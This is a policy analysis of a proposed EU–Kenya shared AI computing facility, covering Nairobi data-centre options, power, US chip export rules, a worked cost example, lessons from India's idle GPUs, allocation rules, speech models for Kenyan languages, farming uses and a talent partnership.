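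iXAfrica's centre on Mombasa Road in Nairobi is the most plausible site for a small facility. The company advertises 4.5 megawatts (MW) of power for computers, 780 racks and 30 kilowatts (kW) per rack, in its entry in Data Center Map's *iXAfrica NBOX1.1*. A rack is the cabinet that holds the servers. Those three figures can't all apply at once, because 780 racks drawing 30 kW each would need 23.4 MW. The centre could run about 150 racks at that level, or all 780 at an average of just under 6 kW. It would still have ample room for a few racks of AI chips, provided that other customers have not already reserved the power. iXAfrica has designed the whole Nairobi campus for 22.5 MW and plans another of 53 MW at Tilisi, outside the city.

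The same building houses Servernah Cloud, a commercial service that the Kenyan firm Atlancis Technologies runs with EverseTech and iXAfrica. Citizen Digital's *Kenya unveils region’s first GPU-Powered AI infrastructure* (2025) reported in November 2025 that startups, researchers and public bodies would be able to train models there on Nvidia chips. Its owners launched it again in 2026, shortly before an AI summit in Nairobi in May. ITWeb Africa's *iXAfrica hosts Kenya’s first sovereign-hosted AI cloud* used the companies' own label, "sovereign-hosted", which here means the machines are in Kenya. iXAfrica's chief executive told The Standard that the platform was "live for the market". The newspaper didn't report the number of chips, so it is unclear whether Servernah has enough for a national programme or only for demonstrations. The EU and Kenya could find out simply by asking for a quote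 for 50,000 GPU-hours.

Qubit Hub, an AI research lab, also plans to use iXAfrica's centre. The Kenyan innovation company Qhala is setting up the lab, with Amini AI providing computing and data infrastructure and Angani providing local cloud services. The partners announced the arrangement at the May summit and want to serve researchers across Africa. Their purpose is similar to that of the EU–Kenya facility, so the EU and Kenya should talk to them before creating a second organisation to do the same work. As with Servernah, the announcement did not include a chip count.

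The state's data centre is at Konza, the technology city the government is building south-east of Nairobi. Konza Technopolis describes it as a Tier III facility, meaning staff can maintain any component without shutting the centre down, and offers cloud services to government and companies. The centre has land and a public mandate, but its equipment is dated. TechTrends KE wrote in *Konza’s Data Centre Was Built for the State* (2026) that what seemed adequate in 2019 "feels thin in 2026".

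Kenya wants a private investor to pay for Konza's expansion. The government's public–private partnership unit approved the proposal in December 2025 and sent it for a feasibility review. The investor would build and run the added capacity, recover its money through service fees and eventually hand the centre to the state. Pulse Kenya's *Konza Technopolis* put the cost of the planned expansion at about $23 million. An investor who relies on fees would have little reason to serve startups free of charge, so someone else would have to pay the fees if startups were to have free access.

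In August 2026 Konza's managers also signed an agreement with Amazon Web Services. Whitehead (2026) reported in *Konza's Technopolis Authority Signs AWS Agreement* that it includes cloud credits for startups and an Outpost, which is a rack of Amazon's equipment on the customer's premises. An Outpost mainly provides ordinary cloud computing. The parties published neither terms nor a timetable.

Cassava has the most ambitious plans for AI chips in Africa, but its Kenyan site is still only planned. In November 2025 the company said it would install AI servers for rent at a forthcoming centre in Nairobi, according to Business Daily's *UK-based firm Cassava to deploy Kenya’s first rentable AI servers*. Four months later, Cassava Technologies' *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories* still listed Kenya among the countries it planned to expand to from South Africa.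 By November 2026 its Cape Town site had more than 2,000 GPUs, but even its second South African site had no opening date. Popa (2026), in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking money to buy more. The EU and Kenya should not count on chips in Nairobi until Cassava has ordered them.

Data-centre space will probably be easier to find than chips. Digital Realty, an American company, has opened a 6.4 MW centre in Nairobi, though ITWeb Africa's *Digital Realty opens 6.4MW Nairobi data centre* noted that the company had not disclosed how much of the capacity customers had already taken. Airtel Africa's subsidiary Nxtra is building a 44 MW centre at Tatu City, outside Nairobi, which it aimed to finish in 2026. allAfrica cited a 2025 industry estimate that East Africa's data centres together drew only 30 MW.

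### Why the geothermal data centre stalled

In May 2024 Ruto announced in Washington that Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, would invest $1 billion in a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, in Kenya's Rift Valley. By September 2026 it had still not been built. Talks had broken down in the spring, but Microsoft had not formally cancelled the project, and Kenya's information ministry insisted that it had not been abandoned.

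Ruto blamed a shortage of electricity for stalling the $1 billion Microsoft–G42 data centre. In Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026), he said the centre would have needed a third of Kenya's generating capacity and that switching it on would have meant cutting off half the country. Tech-ish's *Kenya Stalls $1 Billion Microsoft–G42 Data Centre Plan* (2026) gave the grid's capacity as 3,192 MW, so the full 1,000 MW plan would have needed about 31% of it, slightly less than Ruto claimed. Sandy Okoth, an official at the state agency Invest Kenya, put peak demand at about 2,400 MW, so the full plan would have added about 42% to the peak.

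Okoth said, however, that the companies had planned to begin with a 100 MW pilot, about 4% of peak demand, rather than the full 1,000 MW. A budget of $1 billion also fits the pilot much better than the full plan. TechCabal's *Is Nigeria ready for its first AI data centre in 2026?* (2026) used a figure of $10 million for a 1 MW centre. At that rate, the pilot would cost $1 billion and the full plan $10 billion, excluding chips.

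The disagreement over guarantees better explains why even the pilot failed. Microsoft wanted Kenyan public bodies to commit to buying a set amount of computing capacity each year, and the government would not commit to as much as Microsoft asked, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*. Okoth described a similar dispute with G42, which wanted state guarantees for the full expansion. Kenyan officials also told Semafor that the National Treasury never approved the funding. Ruto had his own reason to stress electricity, since he was using the project to argue for a plan to raise $38 billion for energy and other infrastructure.

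A shared facility of 64 chips would need less than 0.2% of the pilot's power, but its planners would also have to decide who pays for unused hours. At Olkaria, the companies wanted the state to pay, but it refused. In a small public facility, the funder pays by default, which is affordable if everyone has agreed to it beforehand.

### Electricity and cooling

The head of Cassava's data centre business said that 40,000 GPUs would require more than 100 MW, or at least 2.5 kW each, including their share of the servers and networking. At 2.5 kW each, a rough estimate is that 64 chips would need 160 kW and 245 chips would need about 610 kW. Kenya's grid can supply either without difficulty.

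Price and reliability matter more at this size. A power cut during a training run destroys all work since the last save, and diesel for backup generators usually costs more than grid power. A buyer should therefore ask a data centre for its record of outages and what it actually pays per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Advertised reliability ratings describe only the building's design.

The government has pushed two reforms that could help, according to Okoth. Time-of-use tariffs would make electricity cheaper when other customers need less of it, and open access to transmission lines would let a data centre buy directly from a private power producer. Training jobs can easily move to the cheaper hours, but operators would lose money by switching the chips off for the rest of the day, because the chips cost much more per hour than the electricity.

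Many existing server rooms are unsuitable because they cannot cool AI equipment. The Kenya Revenue Authority, planning an upgrade of its own data centre, wrote that conventional cooling copes with 5 to 7 kW per rack, while AI equipment commonly exceeds 10 to 30 kW. By Cassava's ratio, a single server with eight GPUs would draw about 20 kW, more than conventional cooling can handle even if the rack held nothing else.

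At iXAfrica's advertised limit of 30 kW per rack, 64 chips would fit in about eight racks, with one eight-GPU server in each. An executive at Cassava's data centre subsidiary told TechCabal that 25 kW per rack is enough for entry-level AI work if the building can expand. The densest AI racks need 60 to 100 kW and often liquid cooling, so a Kenyan buyer should choose the building and the type of chip together. TechCabal estimates that building a new centre would take 16 to 20 months, not counting the power connection or imported equipment.

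### Export rules on AI chips

The United States changed its restrictions on exports of the most advanced AI chips on 19 November 2026, four days before the Brussels meeting. The new rule abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, an unenforced scheme that had sorted countries into tiers. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to countries in three groups (D:1, D:4 and D:5) or to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

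Kenya is not one of the five named countries, nor is it under a US arms embargo, which is the criterion for group D:5. Locating a facility in Nairobi therefore probably does not trigger a licence requirement, though the buyer should have the supplier confirm Kenya's country group before paying a deposit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) noted that the United Arab Emirates now needs licences too, with an exception for preapproved companies. This requirement could slow Kenyan projects with Emirati partners. Khusoko reported that G42's ties to China had already delayed security clearance for the Olkaria chips.

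The rule also covers a data centre's customers, wherever the centre is. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A facility with 64 or even 245 comparable chips could not reach it alone, but the US counts linked data centres together, so the chips could count towards the threshold if they belonged to a larger commercial network.

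Even a small facility would have to keep records on its customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the US presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is on the list of embargoed countries, so a Kenyan facility that served the whole region would have to record where each corporate customer has its headquarters and who owns it. The rule is interim and open for comment for 60 days, so the details may change before anyone in Kenya orders chips.

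### A worked example

The numbers that follow are an illustration and not the parties' plan. The size of a facility depends on how many GPU-hours its users need:

Usable hours a year = chips × 8,760 × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the year's 8,760 hours in which the chips do useful work. Repairs, failed jobs and quiet weeks keep every facility below 100%. At 70% utilisation, 64 chips provide about 392,000 GPU-hours a year. At the same rate, a full Fast Lane grant of 50,000 hours would occupy about eight chips for a year. Providing 1.5 million hours in one year, the amount that Italy's programme advertised for UNDP's 130 African innovators, would take about 245 chips.

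The cost per GPU-hour follows from a second formula:

Cost per GPU-hour = (yearly share of purchase price + power + hosting + staff) ÷ usable hours

Cassava expects to need up to $720 million for 12,000 GPUs and supporting infrastructure in five countries, according to The Herald Ghana's *Cassava plans $720m AI infrastructure expansion across five African countries* (2026). At that rate of up to $60,000 per GPU, buying 64 with their infrastructure would cost up to $3.84 million, or $960,000 a year if the GPUs stay useful for four years.

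The example uses Cassava's figure of 2.5 kW per chip and adds 25% for cooling and other overheads, in line with the efficiency that iXAfrica advertises. The facility would then use about 1.75 million kilowatt-hours a year. The electricity price of 20 US cents per kilowatt-hour is an assumption, as are the figures for hosting ($200,000 a year) and staff (four people at $60,000 each). The hosting figure is reasonable, because at TechCabal's figure of $10 million per megawatt, 160 kW of data centre costs $1.6 million to build, or about $107,000 a year over 15 years. The rest of the hosting fee would be available for the landlord's upkeep and profit.

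| Cost for 64 chips | Per year | Per GPU-hour at 70% | Per GPU-hour at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of purchase price | $960,000 | $2.45 | $5.71 |
| Power | $350,000 | $0.89 | $2.08 |
| Hosting | $200,000 | $0.51 | $1.19 |
| Staff | $240,000 | $0.61 | $1.43 |
| Total | $1,750,000 | $4.46 | $10.41 |

Utilisation matters more than any single price in the table. An extra 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about 22 cents to the cost of a GPU-hour at 70% utilisation, while a fall in utilisation to 30% would add nearly $6. The table's costs include full power all year, which slightly exaggerates the effect, but a GPU-hour at 30% utilisation would still cost about $8.95 if idle chips used no electricity.

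The total could be too high, because Cassava's $60,000 includes some supporting infrastructure and the example may count part of the hosting twice. It could also be too low, because it leaves out import taxes, interest and spare parts, and a buyer of 64 chips has much less bargaining power than a buyer of 12,000.

Whether this is good value depends on what a cloud company would charge for the same type of chip. Rental prices vary with the chip, the length of the contract and the location. Cassava had not yet published its prices when it announced its own rental service in late 2025, according to ITWeb Brainstorm. In this example, if the cloud price is $5 per GPU-hour, buying the 64 chips is cheaper than renting once they are in use more than 62% of the time. At $4, they would have to be in use more than 78% of the time. Below about $3.12, renting is cheaper even if the chips in Nairobi are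 always in use.

Teams that rent chips also need user support, so its cost belongs on both sides of the comparison. If the four employees provided only that support, the figure to compare with a cloud price would be $3.85 at 70%, rather than $4.46.

Low utilisation raises the cost of a larger facility in the same way. The 245 chips needed for 1.5 million hours would cost about $14.7 million, nearly two thirds of the planned budget for expanding the whole Konza data centre. At 30% utilisation, the same hours would require about 571 chips and cost about $34 million.

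It is hard to predict how heavily Kenya's facility would be used. ITWeb Brainstorm found little sign that African data centres were running many AI workloads in 2025. A year later, Cassava's managers said that their AI facilities had filled up sooner than they expected, though the company was reportedly seeking up to $1 billion at the time, which gave them a reason to emphasise demand. Cassava's experience suggests that some African customers will pay for local chips. Because Cassava sells to large companies as well as startups, it is weaker evidence that Kenyan startups and research institutes alone could keep 64 chips busy.

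A pilot of 250,000 GPU-hours on a host country's machine would measure that demand before the two sides spent much. If the teams used nearly all of the hours and asked for more, that could justify buying 64 chips. If they used only 40,000, the two sides would have found this out without buying $3.84 million worth of hardware that ages.

### Signs of a poor choice

The clearest warning sign in a plan is a budget that covers chips but not the cost of running them. In the example, power, hosting and staff cost about $790,000 a year, or $3.2 million over four years, almost as much as the chips. Donors often find it easier to pay for equipment than for salaries and electricity, and Kenya could not easily cover the gap from Konza's income. Konza earned only 202.9 million shillings (about $1.6 million) in 2025, according to Pulse Kenya, which is less than the total yearly cost of the 64-chip facility.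 Its revenue had fallen by nearly a fifth, partly because customers paid late for cloud services, so a plan that relies on fees from public bodies also deserves some suspicion.

Chips can also become outdated before they are heavily used. If utilisation is 20% in the first year, 40% in the second and 70% in the third and fourth, it averages 50%, and each GPU-hour costs about $6.24. When heavy use begins in the third year, the chips are already two years old, while users' competitors are renting new ones. Buying 16 chips first and adding more when the queue grows would reduce this risk, although the price per chip might be higher.

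Planners should worry if the proposed size grows while the list of customers does not. The power requirement at Olkaria rose from 60 MW to 1,000 MW, according to Whitehead's September article, and the project still had no agreed buyer for its capacity. A proposal for the shared facility should name the first 20 or 30 teams that will use it and estimate how many hours each will need.

Waste can be harder to notice with cloud credits. If a ministry buys a year's worth at once and its teams need six months to prepare their data, half the credits may expire unused. The contract should start each team's credit period when the team first logs in, and let the ministry reassign unused credits.

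## Allocating computing time and using it for languages and farming

The EU and Kenya have called the proposed facility "open-access" but have not announced who would get computing time or what users would owe in return. In India, slow and costly access has left most of a public programme's chips idle. Kenya's chips could also go unused, because languages and farming, the two uses named in the November agreement, often need less computing than one might expect. By a rough estimate, a team can adapt an existing speech model to a Kenyan language with about 270 GPU-hours. If the language has no recordings yet, collecting and transcribing the speech would cost about nine times as much as the computing.

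### Deciding who gets the hours

Someone will have to decide whether the facility's users can include a ministry, a student, or the Nairobi office of a foreign company. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) describes the strict rules of the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's main AI programme. Startups need official recognition and experience in AI. Researchers need an h-index of at least 5, which means at least five papers with at least five citations each. Such rules keep out people who would waste the computing time, but also many of the beginners whom a Kenyan facility would presumably want to help. For students, a supervisor's signature would be an easier requirement to meet.

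The simplest way to rank requests is first come, first served, which is quick and needs few staff. But Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, argued in *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) that it favours organisations that already know how to write proposals. He would give researchers in fields such as multilingual language processing a basic allocation with little paperwork, and let startups earn more hours by showing results. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India would instead concentrate the chips on a few deserving players, because the most advanced models benefit from scale.

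Balaji's argument is reasonable for India, which is trying to build its own large models. It applies much less to a facility with 64 chips, which could not train a leading model even if one team used all of them. Kenya would therefore lose little by dividing the hours among many teams.

Quotas can stop startups from crowding out universities, or the reverse, but a fixed quota wastes computing hours whenever the favoured group has nothing to run. A better version would reserve hours for universities until the start of each week and then release any they had not booked.

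Free access has a similar drawback, since people tend to ask for more than they need. Charging everyone would exclude students and many startups, so a reasonable compromise is to make small allocations free and charge companies for larger ones.

The table below shows how EuroHPC and India handle these questions and how Kenya might. The last column is an illustration that neither side has proposed.

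| Question | EuroHPC's AI Factories | IndiaAI Mission | Possible Kenyan rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply? | Organisations in eligible countries | Recognised startups, small firms, public bodies and established researchers | Organisations working in Kenya, and students with a supervisor |
| Small requests | Basic checks within two working days for Playground | Automatic monthly approval below 5,000 GPU-hours | Basic checks within a week, up to 500 GPU-hours |
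| Large requests | Expert panel above 50,000 GPU-hours | Committee review | Expert review above 5,000 GPU-hours |
| Price | Free to small firms that use it for innovation | Subsidy of up to 40% for most uses | Free up to 500 GPU-hours, then a fee for companies |
| Publication | Acknowledgement and a final report | No duty to share models or data | A public summary, and open models where the public paid for most of the work |

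Users also need support, and Kenya already has a possible partner. The French company Mistral AI agreed in May 2026 to work with Qhala, the Nairobi company behind Qubit Hub. They plan a training camp and an incubator, and Mistral promised East African startups technical onboarding and mentoring, according to allAfrica's *How Women Are Paving Their Own Way Through Africa's Tech Sector*. A public facility could pay for places in such a programme instead of building its own.

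### India's idle chips

In India, private cloud companies install the chips, and the government mainly subsidises the users it approves rather than buying chips itself. This has let the programme's nominal capacity grow very quickly. By June 2026 the companies had signed up more than 45,000 GPUs, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026).

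Use has grown much more slowly. The application portal opened in March 2025, and by February 2026 Takshashila counted just over 300 users and 15,114 of about 40,000 GPUs in use. The Economic Times found lower figures in a letter from the programme to its cloud companies, according to the website veda.ng. The companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, the programme had assigned 12,638 of them, and users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. Takshashila's higher count may include GPUs assigned to users who had not started work. At 22% utilisation, the 64-chip facility in the earlier example would cost about $14 per GPU-hour.

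Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributed the underuse to slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money. India's Press Information Bureau advertised the chips at 65 rupees an hour, well under a dollar, but veda.ng found that this price was for entry-level chips. An Nvidia H100, which is better suited to training, cost more than twice as much, and most users had to pay at least part of the bill.

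In August the government told parliament that it had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours, as the news agency ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is a generous average of about 39,000 hours per project, but the total is less than 3% of what 45,000 GPUs could supply in one year.

Two months later, a senior official admitted that there was "not enough uptake" and said the companies would be encouraged to sell spare capacity abroad, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). For the next 10,000 GPUs, the government plans to buy five years of computing time in advance and allocate it as people apply. This would shift the cost of idle chips from the companies to taxpayers. Microsoft sought a similar commitment from Kenya at Olkaria.

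India also shows how one large user can distort the totals. According to press reports collected by veda.ng, the startup Sarvam AI received 4,096 H100s for six months to build an Indian language model. Run nonstop, these would provide about 18 million GPU-hours, nearly twice what the government approved for all 237 projects. The official total for those projects presumably leaves out such awards. A Kenyan facility that reported only its overall utilisation could look busy while one company used most of it, so it should also publish the share that went to its five largest users.

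Kenya should, however, copy one feature of the programme, IndiaAI's public register, *Number of Our Users*. It lists each applicant, the number and type of GPUs, the subsidy, the length of the project and the date by which the applicant must start. This deadline lets a facility take back hours from a team that is not ready. Kenya's version should also list the hours each team has used.

Takshashila proposed a more radical change, giving users vouchers to spend with any cloud company that meets common technical standards. In return, users would release their models and datasets openly. Vouchers would suit Kenya while demand is uncertain, but they have the same drawbacks as other cloud credits.

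### Speech data in Kenyan languages

Most of Kenya's more than 60 languages have almost no data for training a model. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) reported that Swahili had over 20 datasets, while more than 50 languages had no public digital resources. One of the Swahili collections has over 200,000 sentences and 100 hours of crowdsourced speech, according to *State of NLP in Kenya* (Amol, Chimoto and colleagues, 2024). Over 70% of the public datasets for Kenyan languages contain only text, which is of limited use for a voice service.

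AfriVoices-KE attempts to fix this for five languages. Researchers from Maseno University and several other institutions collected 3,005 hours of speech from 4,677 people, who recorded themselves on a phone app reading sentences aloud or talking about a question or picture. About 78% of the speech is spontaneous. The recordings are free to use under an open licence, but developers must fill in a form, and the terms forbid using them for surveillance.

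The table shows word error rates for some of these languages, taken from *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (Akera, Nafula and colleagues, 2025) and *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (Gatere, 2026). Word error rate, the standard measure, is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The two studies used different models and test recordings, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

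| Language | Hours in AfriVoices-KE | Of which farming and food | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuyu | 754 | 268 | 30% (Akera and colleagues), 43% (Gatere) |
| Dholuo | 723 | 223 | 34% (Gatere) |
| Kalenjin | 521 | 159 | 69% (Gatere) |
| Maasai | 505 | 209 | Neither team tested it |
| Somali | 502 | 246 | Neither team tested it |

More than a third of the speech is about farming and food, because the researchers chose to make it the largest topic. This helps the EU and Kenya, since someone building a voice assistant for farmers could use data that already contain the names of crops, pests and fertilisers.

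Not all of it is ready for training, however, because developers usually need transcripts of the recordings, and the team had transcribed only 60% of the spontaneous Dholuo speech. The speakers are also unlike most farmers. About 64% had been to college or university and under 3% had only primary schooling. Of those who gave their age, few were over 40. A system trained on this speech might work noticeably worse for a 60-year-old farmer than its test results suggest.

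### Adapting a speech model, step by step

Developers almost always build a speech model for a small language by fine-tuning, which means taking a model that has learned from many languages and training it further on recordings of the new one. Gatere, of C-elo Labs, described this process for Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin in unusual detail.

1. Choose a model. Gatere used Nemotron 3.5, a speech model from Nvidia with about 637 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Another developer had already adapted it to Kenyan Swahili. Gatere expected this to help because recordings from Kenya share names, loanwords and background conditions, but did not test whether it was better than starting from Nvidia's original.
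2. Clean the data. Of 117,564 Dholuo recordings meant for training, Gatere kept 92,287. Most of the rest had no transcript or were too long. In the Kikuyu transcripts, the letters ĩ and ũ had often turned into other characters, so Gatere corrected the clear cases and dropped the doubtful ones.
3. Set aside recordings for testing. This went wrong with Kalenjin. Some test recordings were also in the set that Gatere used to choose the best version of the model, so the 69% error rate may be too favourable.
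4. Train the model. It transcribes a batch of recordings, and the software compares the result with the human transcripts and slightly adjusts the parameters. The last stage for Kikuyu repeated this 70,000 times, with a check on separate recordings after every 1,000 steps.
5. Test it under realistic conditions. A live service has to transcribe people while they are still talking. Gatere's system could listen about a second ahead before committing to a word. Cutting this to about a quarter of a second raised the word error rate by roughly 0.9 percentage points.

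The Kikuyu error rate fell from 53% to 43% over the stages for which Gatere published results. That is still high, but many of the errors were minor. Ignoring spaces, only about 8% of characters were wrong, in both Kikuyu and Dholuo. The system often identified the right sounds but divided them into words differently from the transcriber. Such text might be good enough for a program that searches for advice on maize disease, but a court or a hospital could not rely on it.

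More training data help a lot at first and then much less. Akera and colleagues, at the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI, fine-tuned OpenAI's Whisper model on different amounts of speech in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language and a relative of Kikuyu. The word error rate was 44% without fine-tuning, 12.5% with 50 hours of data, 9.8% with 200 hours, and 7.1% with about 1,400 hours.

Their Kikuyu model had 270 hours but did much worse, at 30%. This is probably partly because the Kinyarwanda recordings were cleaner. The team found noisy or unclear transcripts in 39% of the Kikuyu samples with the highest error rates, so some of the model's apparent errors may have been mistakes in the transcripts. A Kenyan team with 200 hours of poor transcripts would therefore do better to pay people to correct them than to ask for more GPU-hours.

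Gatere has kept the finished models private, although the recordings used to build them are openly licensed. A facility with a publication rule would need to decide whether to allow this. Requiring open release would let other Kenyan developers build on the work, but it could drive away companies that want to sell their models. A one-year delay before release might satisfy both the developers and the companies.

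### How many GPU-hours a language needs

As an illustration, suppose a team wants to build a speech recogniser for a Kenyan language that has no recordings. It collects 200 hours of speech and fine-tunes Whisper. The computing it needs is:

GPU-hours = number of runs × chips × (training time + testing time)

Akera and colleagues' 200-hour model took 6.7 hours to train on an H100 and 2.4 hours to test, or 9.1 GPU-hours in total, assuming one chip for both. Teams usually do more than one run because they find mistakes in their data and try different settings. Thirty such runs would take 273 GPU-hours and cost about $1,200 at the earlier estimate of $4.46 per GPU-hour.

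Gatere's records suggest that this is a realistic amount. The dates in the output folder names imply that a Kalenjin run of 70,000 steps took at most 36 hours on an H200, a slightly newer chip. At that speed, all five Kalenjin stages would have needed less than 140 GPU-hours.

Recording and transcribing the speech costs far more. AfriVoices-KE paid speakers 2,000 shillings per approved hour and transcribers 5,000 shillings per hour. If the transcribers' rate was for an hour of audio, 200 hours would cost 1.4 million shillings, or about $10,800, excluding reviewers, travel and finding speakers. If the EU and Kenya want working speech recognition in more languages, spending on transcription would therefore do more good than spending the same amount on chips.

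A 64-chip facility could supply the computing for more than 1,400 such projects a year. Kenya has far fewer languages than that, so adapting speech models can't use all of the facility's capacity.

Training a large text model from scratch would, but it is probably too ambitious. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word:

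GPU-hours = 6 × parameters × tokens ÷ (operations per second × 3,600)

EKA-1, a model that the Indian government presented in November 2026, has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, according to Financial Express. If every parameter is active for every token and an H100 achieves 400 trillion useful operations a second, training such a model takes about 810,000 GPU-hours. This would occupy the whole 64-chip facility for two years, leaving no capacity for other users.

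Running services for the public is a more likely source of demand. One chip running all year uses 8,760 GPU-hours, 32 times as much as the whole fine-tuning project. Demand in India is shifting this way. Abhijeet Kate, who co-founded a cloud consultancy, told Singh that training still used about 80% of GPU-hours, but more than 60% of startups requesting access wanted to run models rather than train them.

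Many small services can share a chip. Gatere's Dholuo system transcribed 12.2 hours of test audio in 222 seconds, nearly 200 times faster than playback. It processed the audio in batches, which is more efficient than handling live calls, but a service with a few hundred callers a day would still leave its own chip idle almost all the time. The rules should require small services to share chips and reserve whole ones for teams that can show enough traffic.

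### What limits AI on Kenyan farms

Farmers need a correct diagnosis or forecast, and then a reason and the money to act on it. Computing power helps mainly with the diagnosis or forecast, and even there a shortage of it is often not the main obstacle.

PlantVillage Nuru, for example, is a phone app that detects crop diseases. *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model* (Mrisho et al., 2020) compared the app with people in East Africa at recognising two viral diseases of cassava and the damage from a mite. The app was right 65% of the time, government farm advisers 40–58% and farmers 18–31%. Checking six leaves per plant raised the app's accuracy in the field to 74–88%.

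The app runs on a smartphone without an internet connection, so it needs no data centre once its developers have trained the model, but many poor farmers lack a smartphone. The study measured diagnosis, not harvests. A farmer who learns that a plant has a virus still has to pull it up and find healthy cuttings to replace it.

Satellites avoid the need for a smartphone, at least when the user is a ministry or an insurer. *Satellite-based assessment of yield variation and its determinants in smallholder African systems* (Burke and Lobell, 2017) estimated maize yields in western Kenya from images with one-metre resolution and compared the estimates with surveys of thousands of fields over two years. At best, the estimates accounted for about 40% of the variation in the surveyed yields.

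Part of the disagreement between the satellite estimates and the surveys came from errors in the surveys. The two agreed best where the researchers had measured a field's area precisely and where the field was large, so that rounding errors mattered less. The satellite estimates also detected the benefits of fertiliser and hybrid seed about as well as the surveys did. Better measurements on the ground would probably have improved the results more than additional computing.

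Kenya now has a larger project of this kind, in which its agriculture ministry will work with Microsoft, the Italian Space Agency and NASA Harvest, a food security programme, to apply AI to satellite data, The Standard reported from the Nairobi AI Forum in February 2026. Processing images of a whole country every few days takes much more computing than a phone app, so the project could become one of the shared facility's larger users. France's development agency, AFD, and a French research institute also want to create an African and European supercomputing network whose subjects include agriculture, according to The Standard's *AFD unveils new Africa investments in energy, AI and entrepreneurship*. The EU and Kenya should find out whether that network would give Kenyan researchers computing time before they pay for the same capacity themselves.

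The best evidence on advice by phone comes from studies of ordinary text messages, without AI. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) combined six experiments in Kenya and Rwanda with tens of thousands of farmers. The messages recommended particular farm inputs, and the researchers used administrative records to see who followed the advice. The messages raised the odds of following it by 22%. If 20% of farmers would have bought an input without the messages, about 23% would buy it after getting them.

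The effect was small, but texts are so cheap that they could still be worth the money. More detailed information and follow-up phone calls did not clearly increase the effect, so a voice assistant may not transform farming just by giving better answers. An assistant that speaks Dholuo might reach people who can't read a text, and it can answer questions, which the messages in these experiments mostly could not. Its developers should test whether it changes what farmers do more than plain texts do before they ask for a chip that runs all year.

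### What a talent partnership could contain

The talent partnership that the EU and Kenya agreed to explore would be most useful if it trained people for jobs that the rest of the agreement creates. Kenyan engineers could spend three to six months in an AI Factory's user support team and then do the same work for Kenyan startups. Doctoral students could register at a Kenyan university, have a second supervisor in Europe and use European computers for part of their research. Short exchanges for lecturers would cost less and reach more students, since one lecturer may teach hundreds.

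An EU partnership could pay for more places under two existing arrangements, which would be quicker than creating a new scholarship. Africa–Europe CoRE AI's *Kujenga Akwaaba Framtid* describes a yearly cycle in which African students take a six-week AI course on their own campus, go on a research visit to Europe and return to teach the next group. Italy and Kenya signed a memorandum in February 2026 that covers exchanges of students, lecturers and researchers, and joint projects in AI, supercomputing and farm technology, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Italia and Kenya sign memorandum of understanding on university and research* (2026).

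France and Kenya have a programme to help young African researchers turn AI research into businesses and jobs. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya and France Push Africa Forward AI Clusters Across Six Countries*, reported that €1.9 million of its funding would go to African language models. Split evenly among the six countries, that would be about €317,000 each. This is very little for training large models, but it would pay for a lot of data. At the rates AfriVoices-KE paid, the whole sum would buy more than 30,000 hours of recorded and transcribed speech, not counting reviewers and field costs. It would make sense for France to pay for data and for an AI Factory to supply the computing.

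Europe might train Kenya's best engineers and then hire them. President Emmanuel Macron acknowledged this risk in Nairobi in May 2026, when he spoke of talented people who "will stay and help the country to develop", according to Radio Generation's *France calls for joint Africa–Europe push to build digital and AI systems* (2026). Macron also announced 50 digital centres that would train up to a million young Africans by 2030. That is an average of up to 20,000 people per centre, so presumably most will get short courses and few will become specialists whom European companies would recruit.

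Good figures on the emigration of Kenyan AI engineers are hard to find, and other professions are an unreliable guide. *New data on African health professionals abroad* (Clemens and Pettersson, 2008) estimated that about half of Kenya-born doctors lived abroad around 2000, compared with fewer than one in ten nurses. AI engineers may be more like the doctors, because employers in rich countries compete for them, but unlike doctors they can work for a foreign company without leaving Nairobi.

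Emigration can also benefit the country people leave. Khanna and Morales (2017), in *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream*, found that the prospect of working in the United States led more Indians to learn computer science. Many never left or later came back, and India's software industry grew as a result. But this worked because far more people trained than could get American visas. A partnership that chose 20 Kenyans and sent all 20 to Europe would not have the same effect.

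Having good jobs waiting would protect Kenya better than a contract that obliges people to return, which is difficult to enforce and may put off the best applicants. Microsoft's decision to close its engineering operations in Nairobi makes such jobs harder to provide, at least for now. It would be better to offer each engineer a paid post in Kenya before the visit to Europe begins, and to offer only as many places as there are posts. The partnership should publish where its participants are working two years after they finish. CoRE AI's website features one former participant who started a PhD and another who is building a company, but a few such stories can't show how many people came back.

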